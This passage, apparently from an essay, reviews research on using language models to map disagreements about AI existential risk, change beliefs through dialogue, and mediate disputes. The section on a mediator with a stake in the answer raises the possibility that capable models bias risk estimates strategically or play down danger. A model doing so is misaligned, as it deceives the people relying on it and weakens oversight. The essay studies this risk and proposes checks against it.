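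The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions, and searched each pair for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder in each column below.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
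|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

In a typical pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with many well-behaved systems available to contain a bad one, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks a single failure could be final. More generally, the optimists treated AI as something people design and can therefore control, while the pessimists thought its abilities emerge in ways its makers do not foresee.

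When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to AI companions, values played a larger part, with guests disagreeing over whether a relationship with a machine can be worth as much as one with a person. This suggests that the method can detect disagreements about values, even though guests rarely state their values aloud and the models had to infer 42% of the value judgements. The 2023 collaboration, in which people had two months to bring up their values, also found that expectations divided the camps on existential risk.

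The percentages are less reliable. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding which of several disagreements is the root of the others. Also, one host chose all the guests, and people do not always say on a podcast what convinced them in private.

Evidence may not settle the dispute soon, even though the dispute is about causes. Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow causal disagreements, but they think this will help observers more than the disputants. The causal claims in this dispute also concern machines that do not yet exist, so LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept the results of every experiment on present systems without giving up their positions.

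### Persuasion by dialogue

Evidence that language models can change entrenched beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a belief each had described. After two exchanges, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs fell by 5. Introducing the model as an expert rather than an AI made no significant difference, so the researchers credit the facts and evidence it supplied.

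The exchange itself also seems to matter. In two experiments on recent events, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that a dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and by about 6 compared with a fixed list of facts.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work on the AI camps. Boissin and colleagues kept only beliefs that contradicted expert consensus, so they knew which way people ought to move. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so an organiser would have to decide which side the model should argue. People who believe a conspiracy theory may also never have heard the detailed rebuttal, whereas the participants in the 2023 collaboration could already state the other side's case.

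A model's success in changing someone's mind also doesn't show that the new belief is better. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models told to promote conspiracy theories moved average belief about as much as models told to debunk them, although very large changes were more common after debunking.

A closer comparison is the forecasting study *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions*, in which 807 adults made 4,564 predictions. Talking to a model that disagreed helped those whose predictions were inaccurate. An organiser could try this with near-term questions about AI, whose answers will eventually be known. For the question about 2100, the organiser could randomly assign the model to argue for a higher risk with half the participants and for a lower one with the rest. If both halves moved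 equally far in opposite directions, the experiment would have measured only the model's skill in argument.

### A mediator with a stake in the answer

A language model may have a conflict of interest in a dispute about AI risk that it wouldn't have in a face-counting task, because the models in these studies come mostly from companies whose products are the subject of the dispute. Training could bias a model towards reassurance, or towards alarm if its developer is worried. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls the problem "epistemic circularity" and warns that more capable models might bias their estimates strategically. The camps would also disagree about how serious this conflict of interest is. A concerned participant may fear that the model would deliberately play down the danger, while a sceptic may find that fear absurd and worry only about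 the company's commercial interests.

A small bias could have a large effect because people seem to like machine mediators. Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, trained one to write statements of common ground on social and political issues. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved towards a shared view.

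The workshop report recommends validation, a variety of methods and human oversight. The safest rule is to give the model only work that the disputants can check. It can summarise a position if the person who holds it approves the summary before anyone else reads it, and it can draft questions if people from both camps choose among them. Using models from several developers would protect against one company's bias, but not against errors that all the models share.

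Another safeguard is to make models argue against each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate 4–10% more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. People who began as sceptics improved too, but by less than those with mainstream beliefs. The result is only moderately encouraging for disagreement about AI risk, because the claims tested had known answers and the question of AI risk doesn't have one yet.

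An organiser can also test for bias directly by giving the model the same pair of arguments twice, swapping which side is presented as the concerned one and which comes first, and checking whether its summary favours a side. A larger test would randomly assign pairs of opponents to a human or a machine mediator. If the pairs with the machine consistently ended with lower or higher estimates of the risk than the pairs with a human, the organiser should find out why before using the machine again.
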